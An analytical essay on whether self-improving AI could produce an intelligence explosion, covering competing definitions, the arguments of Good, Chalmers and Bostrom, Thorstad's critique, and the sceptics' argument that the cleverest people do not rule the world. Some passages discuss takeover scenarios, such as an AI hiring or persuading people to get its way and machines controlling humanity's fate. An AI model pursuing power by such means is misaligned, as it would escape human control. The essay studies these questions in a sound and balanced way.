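# Is an intelligence explosion plausible? Self-improving AI and the argument from differences in human intelligence

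## What would count as an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which speed up the work further, so that capability grows faster and faster. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and would be the last invention people needed to make. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

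Good attached a condition to that last sentence, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Many later writers cut the condition when they quote him, but the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge kept it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Vinge also repeated Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, which did not happen. Vinge himself said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

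The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it can mean a point at which a quantity goes to infinity. Vinge borrowed it for a point at which our models of the world stop working and "a new reality rules". In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he dated his "first in-print fling" at the idea to a January 1983 magazine column. John von Neumann had used the word in conversation decades earlier, but Vinge thought he meant ordinary technical progress getting faster. Vinge saw the creation of minds greater than human ones as the essence of the singularity.

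### Competing definitions

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the word "singularity". One is growth that reaches infinity in finite time, a view he thought few people, if any, considered plausible. Another is the moment at which progress stops accelerating and begins to slow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted the discussion into three schools and complained that people mixed them up. Ray Kurzweil's school expects technology to follow smooth curves that forecasters can use to predict dates. Vinge's holds that nobody can predict what follows the arrival of minds smarter than ours. Good's expects a feedback loop. In their strong forms these views contradict one another, since extending a smooth curve to 2099 means making predictions about the period that Vinge thought unpredictable.

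Public statements still tend to use "singularity" in the loose sense of change too fast for people to foresee or steer. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lectured at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, and introduced the text in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) by writing that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". Yet a month before, he had put his name to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which said that the gains from automating AI research had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, though they were probably getting close. The two statements are easy to reconcile if "singularity" means bewilderingly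 rapid change, but much harder if it means what Good described, which Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took to be the core sense of the term.

Definitions of "intelligence explosion" differ in how much growth they require and how fast it must be. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) defines it as self-improving machines quickly becoming orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than the average person, with growth that accelerates and continues until the machines control humanity's fate. Thorstad is a critic, and a claim this strong is easier to argue against, but he did not invent it. Chalmers has in mind a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel 2011) sets the target at 100 to 1,000 times the human level, but it is much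 less demanding about speed and counts even a century-long climb as "an explosion of sorts".

Chan and colleagues, a group led from the research organisation GovAI, define an intelligence explosion without using a scale of intelligence. They mean a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, and they concede that it is tricky to define this precisely enough to detect it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff and other economists and AI evaluators, reserves the term for the case in which AI capabilities "go to infinity in finite time".

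Whether an intelligence explosion has happened can depend on which of these definitions is used. Suppose that AI systems make five years' worth of progress in six months and then reach a physical limit. Chan and colleagues would call that an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues would not, because nothing went to infinity. For Thorstad, it would depend on how far the systems had surpassed people by the time progress stopped.

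"Recursive self-improvement", the usual name for the mechanism, also has no settled meaning. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied it to signs at Anthropic that AI was helping to speed up AI research. Within weeks, Scientific American, also reporting on Anthropic, explained it as the point at which AI systems can design and build their successors with little human input. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses it for the whole range from people doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases in which the gains soon fizzle out. This broad sense is more useful because it leaves open whether self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion.

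### Five claims that often travel together

Much of the disagreement comes from treating several claims as one:

1. AI surpasses people at intellectual work.
2. AI systems take over the research that makes AI better.
3. AI progress speeds up.
4. The speed-up sustains itself, even when outside inputs such as computing power and human researchers stop growing.
5. Growth is singular, meaning that capability on its current path would reach infinity at a definite date.

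Each can hold without the next. If the law required human staff to carry out all work on new models, people would still do the research even after AI systems outperformed every human scientist. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "automatability" from automation to allow for this case, since AI may be able to match human researchers at equal cost while slow adoption or regulation keeps the humans in their jobs. AI could also overtake people without any acceleration. In the simplest model that Sandberg describes, machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year while human intelligence stays constant, so machines eventually overtake people. This might still look sudden. According to Sandberg, Yudkowsky explains that progress goes unnoticed while machines are far below us, and then carries them quickly through the narrow range in which humans differ from one another.

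A laboratory could automate its research completely without speeding it up, if it replaced its thousand researchers with AI systems that did the same work at the same pace and for the same money. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow is weakest on this point. Cunningham and colleagues cite his sentence as an example of treating full automation as sufficient for an explosion, and they answer that one may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input slows the feedback loop. Clark told Axios that there was a better than 60 per cent chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. Someone could accept that forecast in full and still doubt that an explosion would follow, because the forecast is only about automation.

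Progress can also speed up temporarily. Suppose the efficiency of a laboratory's models doubles once a year, and new coding agents cut this to six months. After two years the easy improvements have run out, the doubling time gradually returns to a year, and the laboratory can shorten it again only by buying more chips. AI accelerated AI research while people remained in charge, so a speed-up does not require full automation, but this one could not continue without additional resources from outside.

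Whether growth is speeding up depends on how it is measured. A quantity that doubles every two years grows by a larger amount each time, but its percentage growth rate stays the same. As Thorstad points out, such exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms, and it would take twenty years to produce a thousandfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter measure, by which progress accelerates when the percentage growth rate rises, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

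Even that does not imply singular growth. Chalmers quotes an early argument of Yudkowsky's in which AI systems design their own processors: the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years. If the second doubling instead took half as long as the first, the third a third as long as the first, and so on, every doubling would still be quicker than the last, but the total time would have no upper bound, so speed would never become infinite. The tenth doubling would come after almost six years, the hundredth after a little more than ten, and the thousandth after about fifteen. Ord shows that there is a whole class of growth of this kind, faster than any exponential but not singular, which the standard equations in the field leave out.

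The distinction between the two matters less in practice than it might seem. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity would reach infinity. Modellers expect something to prevent that, and they use a singular curve because it may fit part of the path well.

From here on, "intelligence explosion" means a self-sustaining acceleration in AI capability, driven by AI improving AI. This matches what Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration, and is weaker than what they call an explosion. Chan and colleagues treat such an acceleration as necessary for a software-driven explosion, but say the explosion must also be dramatic. The definition used here includes even a very gentle acceleration, which few people would call an explosion, so the size and speed of the gains remain separate questions. Its advantage is that evidence can bear on it, whereas nobody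 can observe an approach to infinity or measure "a thousand times human intelligence".

What counts as an outside input depends on how much of the process AI has taken over. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three cases: a software explosion, which needs only better software; one that also needs AI to improve chip technology; and a "full-stack" explosion, which needs AI to improve chip production as well. Computing power is an outside input to a software explosion but part of what the loop produces in a full-stack one. Software gets most of the attention because a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while a new chip factory takes years.

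### Intelligence, capability and power

Good wrote as though intelligence were a single quantity that a machine could have more or less of. Chalmers says that his argument requires intelligence to exist and to be comparable between systems. Loosemore grants that no precise and objective measure extends far beyond the human range, and relies on common sense instead. Cognitive tests for people score them relative to other people. Unlike a weight in kilograms, a score does not measure an amount, so someone with an IQ of 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 100.

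For machines, it is safer to speak of capability, meaning what a system can do, measured by the tasks it completes. Capability need not rise evenly. Cunningham and colleagues allow for systems that get better at optimising AI research benchmarks without getting better at most economically valuable work. The amount of AI labour can also grow without the systems becoming cleverer. If engineers cut the computation needed to run a model to a tenth, the same chips yield ten times as much labour. Ord notes that several recent models of an "intelligence explosion" describe this kind of growth, and that "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion" would be a better name. Vinge raised a similar concern about speed, asking whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

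Power, meaning control over resources and over what other people do, is different from capability. A brilliant mathematician may have far less of it than a dull heir to a large fortune. Similarly, a machine could solve problems that no person can solve while people still decide which problems it works on and how its answers are used. Whether AI will reach that level of capability and whether that capability would lead to power are therefore separate questions.

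### Differences between people as evidence

Arguments about an intelligence explosion rely heavily on evidence about differences between people, and following these arguments requires two statistical terms. A standard deviation (SD) is the usual unit of spread in a population. On IQ tests the average is 100 and one SD is 15 points, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about one in forty-four scores above 130, two SDs above average. A correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship, from −1 (perfect but inverse) through 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). If test scores and pay had a hypothetical correlation of 0.3, people two SDs above average on the test would be expected to earn, on average, 0.6 SDs more than the mean. Many of them would still earn less than the mean, and most of the variation in pay would be related to other things.

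Both sides of the debate appeal to differences in human intelligence. Some argue that because gifted people achieve so much more than ordinary people, minds slightly better than the best human minds would achieve vastly more. Chan and colleagues make a cautious version of this argument when they discuss how better AI adds to the research workforce. They suggest that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius, in which case gains in capability would be worth more than the usual models assume. Sceptics point out that the cleverest people are neither the richest nor the most powerful, and infer that more intelligence need not bring runaway gains. The two observations are compatible, because gifted people can discover far more than others without gaining the most wealth or power.

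## The classic arguments for an explosion and their growth premise

Good reached his "unquestionably" in very few steps, and the abstract of Good's paper needs only two sentences for the main inference. Set out as premises, with one that he left unstated, the argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
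3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. *(Unstated)* Each improvement makes the next at least proportionately easier, so the gains do not shrink from one machine to the next.
5. Machine intelligence therefore climbs until it leaves human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows from the two before it, but it yields only one better machine. Chalmers extends the argument to a series. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, then that machine, being better at design than people, can design something better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. Yet an endless series of improvements need not go far. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the second improves on itself by 5 per cent, the third by 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, but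 the series levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point. Yudkowsky later described the issue as one of "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much new ability comes from putting existing ability back into the work.

Chalmers retells a parody, thought up by a teacher at a discussion in Berkeley, that shows how much Good's argument depends on the unstated premise. A superteacher is someone who surpasses all existing teachers at teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This argument has the same form as Good's, but few people would accept its conclusion, because a teacher who is 10 per cent better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the human brain limits what any pupil can learn. Designing AI may well be different, since engineers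 can rebuild a program in ways that nobody can rebuild a pupil. But then the case for an explosion depends on that difference, which Good's argument does not establish.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers rebuilt Good's paragraph as an argument with three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person; if so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person; and if so, there will soon be superintelligence. He allows centuries for the first and decades for each of the others, and qualifies all three with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban.

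Chalmers argues that human-level AI is possible because the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. His argument for AI beyond the human level relies on methods that people can extend. Programming is one such method, since programmers can nearly always improve a program, whereas copying a brain more faithfully does not make it cleverer.

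Chalmers takes the step to superintelligence from Good but states a premise that Good left out. This premise, the "proportionality thesis", is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If one machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than another, the best machine it can design is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the best the other can design. If each machine designs one that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence increases a hundredfold after 49 rounds.

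The thesis would fail if intelligence had a ceiling not far above the human level, if returns diminished, or if more intelligent systems were not better designers. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious of these obstacles, and he narrows his claim to guard against them. He needs proportionality to hold only for some type of system, and only for as many rounds as it takes to reach superintelligence. The ability that grows can also be something other than intelligence, as long as having more of it brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. Programming might be such an ability, though an explosion in programming would matter to most people only if other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, rose too.

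If every round takes equally long, proportionality gives only exponential growth, which doesn't count as acceleration here. Chalmers gets acceleration by also assuming that later machines run on faster hardware and so finish each round sooner.

Two years later, Chalmers replied to 26 contributions to a symposium on his article. He wrote that the prospects for a full-blown singularity might depend largely on the proportionality thesis and related questions, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the contributors had focused on the thesis.

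### The example of Alan Turing

The evidence that Chalmers offers for the thesis is a difference between people. Thorstad calls this "the observational argument", and it goes as follows:

1. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, was only a little better at design than an average person.
2. Turing's work led to the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.
3. Small differences in design capacity can therefore lead to large differences in the resulting systems.
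4. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence should therefore bring a gain of 10 per cent or more in the next generation.

The argument draws a conclusion about intelligence from evidence about design capacity. Thorstad objects that the two are different, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less capable of designing a computer. The argument could be restated in terms of design capacity throughout, as Chalmers's more general version allows, but the resulting systems would then need design capacity too, and it is not obvious that the computers Turing designed had any. Thorstad also doubts that the difference in design capacity between Turing and an average person was small. The main evidence of Turing's ability as a designer is what he designed, so a large difference in results suggests a large difference in ability. Without a separate measure of design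 capacity, nobody can tell whether the results grew more or less than proportionately to it.

Even a sound example would come from a single point near the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Thorstad grants that returns can be high at such a time, but he denies that they stay high through a long process of self-improvement. Over many rounds, even a small decline in each gain matters a great deal. If the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is 95 per cent as large as the one before, the next two are 9.5 per cent and about 9 per cent, a decline that would be hard to notice. Yet capability levels off at about seven times its starting level and never reaches the hundredfold increase.

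Ord reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Whether growth runs to infinity depends on the returns at every level of capability, so measurements over a limited range can neither establish nor rule out infinite growth unless one assumes a particular equation. Ord would still treat more-than-proportionate returns over some range as evidence for an explosion, and would also want to know how the returns were changing. The Turing example cannot show how they were changing because it is a single observation.

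### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the growth premise a more general form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The rate of improvement is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance.

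The formula makes no prediction until someone says how both quantities change. If the system does most of the work on its own improvement, and optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence, everything depends on recalcitrance:

| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Growth in intelligence | Percentage growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| rises in proportion | linear | falls |
| stays constant | exponential | stays the same |
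| falls in inverse proportion | hyperbolic, reaching infinity at a definite date | rises |

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, works out the two slower cases and counts exponential growth as an explosion. By the definition used here, an explosion would occur only if recalcitrance fell or if optimisation power rose more than proportionately with intelligence.

Bostrom did assume falling recalcitrance. In his model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his book, he called the whole transition from human-level AI to superintelligence a slow takeoff if it lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one if it lasts months or years, and a fast one if it lasts minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff highly likely.

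He justifies this with Moore's law, the historical doubling of hardware capacity about every two years. He supposes that a system doubles in capacity every eighteen months while the effort put into it stays roughly constant. Each doubling adds more capacity than the last for the same effort, so recalcitrance must be falling in inverse proportion to capacity. Once the system adds its own growing effort, growth becomes hyperbolic.

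The deduction is valid, but Thorstad rejects both suppositions. An economic study he cites found that doubling hardware capacity took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, so the effort was not constant. And the hardware capacity that Moore's law describes is not intelligence. Bostrom also lists developments that could keep recalcitrance low, including more hardware, more text for the system to read (such as the Library of Congress) and a single clever software insight. Thorstad finds the first two plausible but sees no reason why they should take a system all the way to superintelligence. He thinks that appealing to a single insight merely restates the hope that an explosion will happen.

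Benthall tries to show from first principles that recalcitrance is high. He argues that intelligence involves prediction and that a system can improve its predictions only by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or obtaining better data. Calculations can be at most perfectly accurate, the hardware limits speed, a system has no intelligent way to choose its own starting assumptions, and data must come from the outside world. This establishes that self-modification on fixed hardware has limits, but not that present systems are near them.

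### Thorstad's wider case

Thorstad also gives reasons for doubt that do not depend on faults in Chalmers's or Bostrom's arguments. He places the burden of proof on those who predict that machines will surpass people by as much as people surpass mice. He considers this an extraordinary claim, which starts with a low probability and needs strong evidence. He adds that good ideas become harder to find, that one process that is hard to speed up can delay all the others, and that hardware runs into limits of energy, money and physics. The transistors in the best circuits are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

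These considerations allow for a temporary speed-up but count against growth that continues through many factors of ten. Thorstad compares such growth to that of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A model published in 1960 implied that population would become infinite by 2026. Instead growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

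People also disagree about how long the growth must last. In the comments on *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of Thorstad's paper, one reader asked why an explosion would need more than a few days. A defender of the paper answered that accelerating growth that soon stops would resemble the population boom, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The reply was that the break occurs when humans are no longer the smartest agents in the world. If that is right, growth could level off and still cause a break in history, provided it leveled off well above the human level.

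### The choice of scale

Thorstad's remaining reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the hardware it runs on. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

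For evidence about performance, he cites Thompson, Ge and Manso's *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), which compares computing power with results in several fields. Among chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. In Go, the gain was 246 points. In American weather forecasting, the same increase was associated with a reduction of a third of a degree Fahrenheit in the average error of three-day temperature forecasts. That error fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017, while the computing power available to forecasters grew by about 48 per cent a year.

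In each case exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains. Chess shows why this can happen. If each player had ten possible moves at every turn, a computer would have to examine 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six moves ahead. Thorstad concludes that exponential growth in computing power gives linear improvement at best, so exponential growth in intelligence would need computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

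That conclusion depends on the units. As Ord points out, an Elo rating is a logarithm of a player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, so 242 points multiply the odds by about four. Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained 37.6 points in an average year, which improves the odds against a fixed opponent by about 24 per cent. The programs' improvement was therefore linear in Elo points and exponential in odds, and both descriptions are correct. Part of Thorstad's point still holds after the conversion, since ten times the computing power multiplied the odds by only about four, which is less than proportionate.

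Temperature error, unlike a logarithm, cannot fall below zero. If the straight line that Thompson and colleagues fitted to the data continued, nine more tenfold increases in computing power would remove the last three degrees of error. Accuracy, measured as one divided by the error, would then go to infinity. Real weather is too chaotic to predict perfectly, but the example shows that the choice of measure can create the appearance of an explosion as easily as it can hide one. The transistor comparison also depends on the measure. A 33-million-fold increase is 25 doublings, so counting each doubling as one equal step in intelligence would show a steady climb of one step every two years.

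Defenders of an explosion face the same difficulty. Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as its logarithm. He responds by admitting only measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence well enough, but intuition is a weak guide to whether one machine is twice or ten times as intelligent as another. Bostrom's formula has a similar problem because, as Benthall observes, he gave no units for its terms. Recalcitrance is effort per unit of intelligence, so it depends on the unit. If it is constant on one scale, it rises on the logarithm of that scale.

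Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure that shows consistent exponential growth. One measure now in wide use, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, is based on how long the tasks a system can complete would take a skilled person. Ord describes the recent growth of these "time horizons" as exponential or perhaps faster. But he warns against reading too much into them, because a system with an infinite time horizon would do the kinds of tasks in the test with perfect reliability but might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

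Some conclusions do not depend on the scale. Ord shows that if each of two measures grows without limit whenever the other does, then growth that reaches infinity at a definite date on one also does so on the other. Gentler acceleration, however, may disappear on a logarithmic scale. It is therefore better to measure quantities with natural units that do not depend on how intelligence is defined, such as the time a round of AI research takes or the amount of research work AI systems do.

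### More labour instead of better minds

In defending an explosion, one commenter on *Summary* agrees with Thorstad that "intelligence" is too loosely defined to support a tight argument, but thinks the best case for an explosion does not need the concept. Suppose AI research makes AI labour cheaper, so that the same budget buys the equivalent of more researchers. These additional researchers make the labour cheaper still, and if the price falls fast enough, the amount of research grows hyperbolically. AI systems could then supply orders of magnitude more intellectual labour than people do, even if no single system were orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person.

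The comment also corrects a claim in one of Thorstad's blog posts that progress must slow down if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last. Suppose one doubling gives AI systems twice as much research capacity, and the next requires one and a half times as much work. The next doubling will take only three-quarters as long, even though it is harder. The published paper does not contain this mistake.

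Chalmers similarly argues that even if machines came close to the limits of intelligence, they could still become faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and thinks it would be at least as superior to us as a human is to a dog.

This reply requires extra labour to keep producing useful results, but not minds vastly superior to human ones, so it avoids much of the trouble over scales. Ord regards growth in labour alone as something of a lower bound on what could happen, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. Yet he doubts that even unlimited computing power would let current methods succeed at every kind of intellectual task, because much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. On tasks without such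 a check, performance might level off however much labour was available.

The same commenter disputes Thorstad's starting point, that claims of rapid and sustained growth are extraordinary. The commenter cites an analysis by David Roodman (2020), which suggests that economic growth has been hyperbolic over the very long run, and sees nothing extraordinary in supposing that this pattern will roughly continue. Ord describes an earlier study by the economist Michael Kremer (1993), who found that over the last million years the population growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to population size. Thorstad himself notes that Roodman's model allows for diminishing returns to research.

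The historical pattern makes sustained acceleration less outlandish, but it does not show that the acceleration will resume. Population growth, which Thorstad uses as a warning, is part of the same history, and it stopped being hyperbolic in the twentieth century. In models like Kremer's, better technology supports a larger population, which makes more discoveries. This feedback weakened when rising incomes stopped leading to more children. AI could restore it, because a richer economy can build more chips and run more AI workers. That would be an explosion in labour and output, and the comment's author accepts that it would not by itself imply a singularity in intelligence.

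## The argument that the cleverest people do not rule the world

Chalmers took one gifted man's work as a sign of what better minds could do, but sceptics draw the opposite lesson from gifted people as a group. They argue that if intelligence were as powerful as an intelligence explosion requires, the cleverest people would already run the world, and they plainly do not.

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made this argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He wrote that if the brain alone determined what people could achieve, those with IQs far above the normal range would solve problems previously thought unsolvable and "would take over the world". He concluded that exceptional intelligence does not on its own bring "proportionally exceptional power over your circumstances". Yudkowsky quoted these lines in *A reply to Francois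 Chollet on intelligence explosion*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the same year.

Chollet accepted that intelligence matters over most of its range. In a passage reprinted in Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018), he wrote that someone with an IQ of 130 is far more likely to do well in life than someone with an IQ of 70. He cited Lewis Terman's long study of gifted children and Strenze's review of many studies, which found a visible but fairly weak correlation between IQ and socioeconomic success. But Chollet claimed that the correlation "breaks down after a certain point", and that no evidence shows that a person with an IQ of 170 is more likely to have a great impact in their field than a person with an IQ of 130. He wrote that the physicist Richard Feynman reported a score of 126 and James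 Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, one of 124, and that many mediocre scientists score just as high.

Chollet then asked how many of the roughly 50,000 living people with IQs of 170 or more would ever solve a problem a tenth as significant as the one Watson solved. That number of people is very uncertain. If scores followed a normal curve exactly, about 11,500 people in 2017 would have scored 170 or more on a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, and about 46,000 on a test with a standard deviation of 16.

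Chollet explains this by arguing that a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, tools, other people and a culture. A gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have spoken a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. He thinks surroundings still limit what clever people achieve, and that they would limit machines too. In his view, an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, would probably become no more capable than a smart person. If it could do more, he reasons, people with extremely high IQs would already be achieving far more than they do.

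### Hawking's cat

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made this argument humorously at a conference in Zagreb in 2016. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of his talk, attacks Bostrom's book of the same name. In his example, the physicist Stephen Hawking wants his cat to get into its carrier. Hawking can model the cat's behaviour and devise ways to persuade it, but if the cat refuses, his far greater intelligence doesn't help. Cegłowski expected the objection that Hawking was disabled, and answered that an AI on a server would have no body either and would have to get what it wanted by talking to people. He then replaced Hawking with Einstein, who was burly enough to use force. But force has nothing to do with intelligence, Cegłowski argued, and the cat might do quite well against it. He added that organised groups can fail too, as Australian soldiers with machine guns did in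 the 1930s when they set out to massacre emus and the birds scattered.

These examples compare species, so they concern larger gaps in intelligence than any between people. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* argues that an AI could hire someone online to put the cat in the carrier, that people are easier to persuade than cats, and that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. The last point seems right, because a cat may win one struggle, but people decide where cats live and whether they breed.

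Two of Cegłowski's other examples come closer to Chollet's argument. His roommate was the smartest person he had ever met, and spent his days smoking cannabis and playing the online game *World of Warcraft*. The castaways in the television comedy *Gilligan's Island* included a brilliant professor but could not build a boat. Cegłowski adds that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to start making microchips again. MIRI answers that a single rack of servers could hold several villages of Einsteins, each instantly sharing what it learned with the rest. This would give the stranded designers the colleagues they lack, but they would still need a chip factory.

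### Stronger versions

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace writes that geniuses today live much like people of average intelligence, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". She adds that the clever people who become rich and famous are often writers, comedians or songwriters, who display their intelligence to an audience. Scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions about the world, become rich and famous less often. If intelligence were so useful for getting one's way, she argues, the people who use it to make decisions should do at least as well as those who display it. She allows that the difference may arise only because some professions give most of the rewards to a few stars.

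Grace's explanation, like Chollet's, is that most human power comes from society's shared stock of knowledge and tools. A person twice as clever as anyone else would have a larger share of the same technology, not technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. But Grace describes an exception. If a mathematical problem is slightly too hard for the best mathematician alive, humanity as a whole cannot solve it, so an AI only a little better than that mathematician could surpass all of humanity by solving it.

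Chollet and Grace explain why one clever person achieves little alone. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that extra intelligence might yield less and less because companies and countries operate in a chaotic world, where small unforeseen events have large effects. Beyond some horizon, the best possible forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, so being cleverer soon stops helping leaders who plan years ahead. Barak and Edelman point out that the heads of large firms earn about three times as much as doctors but score lower on average on Swedish army tests. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel likewise observed in *the mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026) that "the physicists are not running the world."

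### Von Neumann, Newton and Einstein

In *Quickies*, a December 2017 blog post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarised Chollet's claim that extraordinarily intelligent people do not achieve correspondingly extraordinary results. He inserted a mock editor's note in the middle of the summary: "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?"

Aaronson's three examples refute the most sweeping form of Chollet's claim, that people with exceptionally high IQs do not in practice solve major outstanding problems. These three solved many, and their intelligence very probably helped. But we cannot tell from them how achievement rises with intelligence, because Aaronson chose them for their achievements and left out any equally clever people who discovered nothing. Newton also died in 1727, before IQ tests existed, so we infer his intelligence from his work, which is the weakness Thorstad found in the Turing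 example. Feynman and Watson are hand-picked too, so neither list can settle how achievement depends on intelligence.

In AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet says that Einstein succeeded because he was a genius who met a big problem at the right time. Otherwise he would have remained a patent clerk, as many people of similar ability probably do today. This explains why high intelligence often leads to nothing remarkable, but it does not make intelligence unimportant, because working on the right problem was not enough. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré worked on the same problem from much better positions than Einstein's, and came close to his theory without reaching it.

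Belshaw's *AI, domination, and moral character* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who used Einstein to make nearly the opposite point to Aaronson's. If the smartest people wanted to dominate others, LeCun said, Einstein and other scientists would have been rich and powerful, "and they were neither". Newton and von Neumann fit this less well, since Newton ran the Royal Mint and von Neumann sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission, but both had far less power than the governments they served. Aaronson's examples therefore weaken the sceptical argument about discovery much more than the one about wealth and power.

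### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets out every step. Put in terms of wealth and power, the argument has four premises:

1. Among people, wealth and power stop rising in step with measured intelligence at high levels.
2. This happens because intelligence itself yields less and less.
3. The pattern continues beyond the human range.
4. A runaway process would need intelligence to convert into gains of this kind.

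The next four sections examine the premises in turn. The first premise is weaker than Chollet's own claim, because it allows some benefit from an IQ above 130 as long as the benefit shrinks.

The second premise is about causes, and some of the sceptics' favourite examples weaken it. If Cegłowski's roommate achieved nothing because he preferred computer games, we can learn little from his life about what he could have achieved with his intelligence had he wanted money or power. LeCun's remark about Einstein has the same problem, because LeCun's point was that intelligence does not create a desire to dominate. Chollet's explanation fits the premise better, but only while people's surroundings stay the same. The same extra intelligence might yield much more with better tools and problems. Barak and Edelman's explanation fits best, but it is about long-range strategy. They expect AI to have a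 large advantage in software development and scientific discovery, and AI research is more like those than like running a country.

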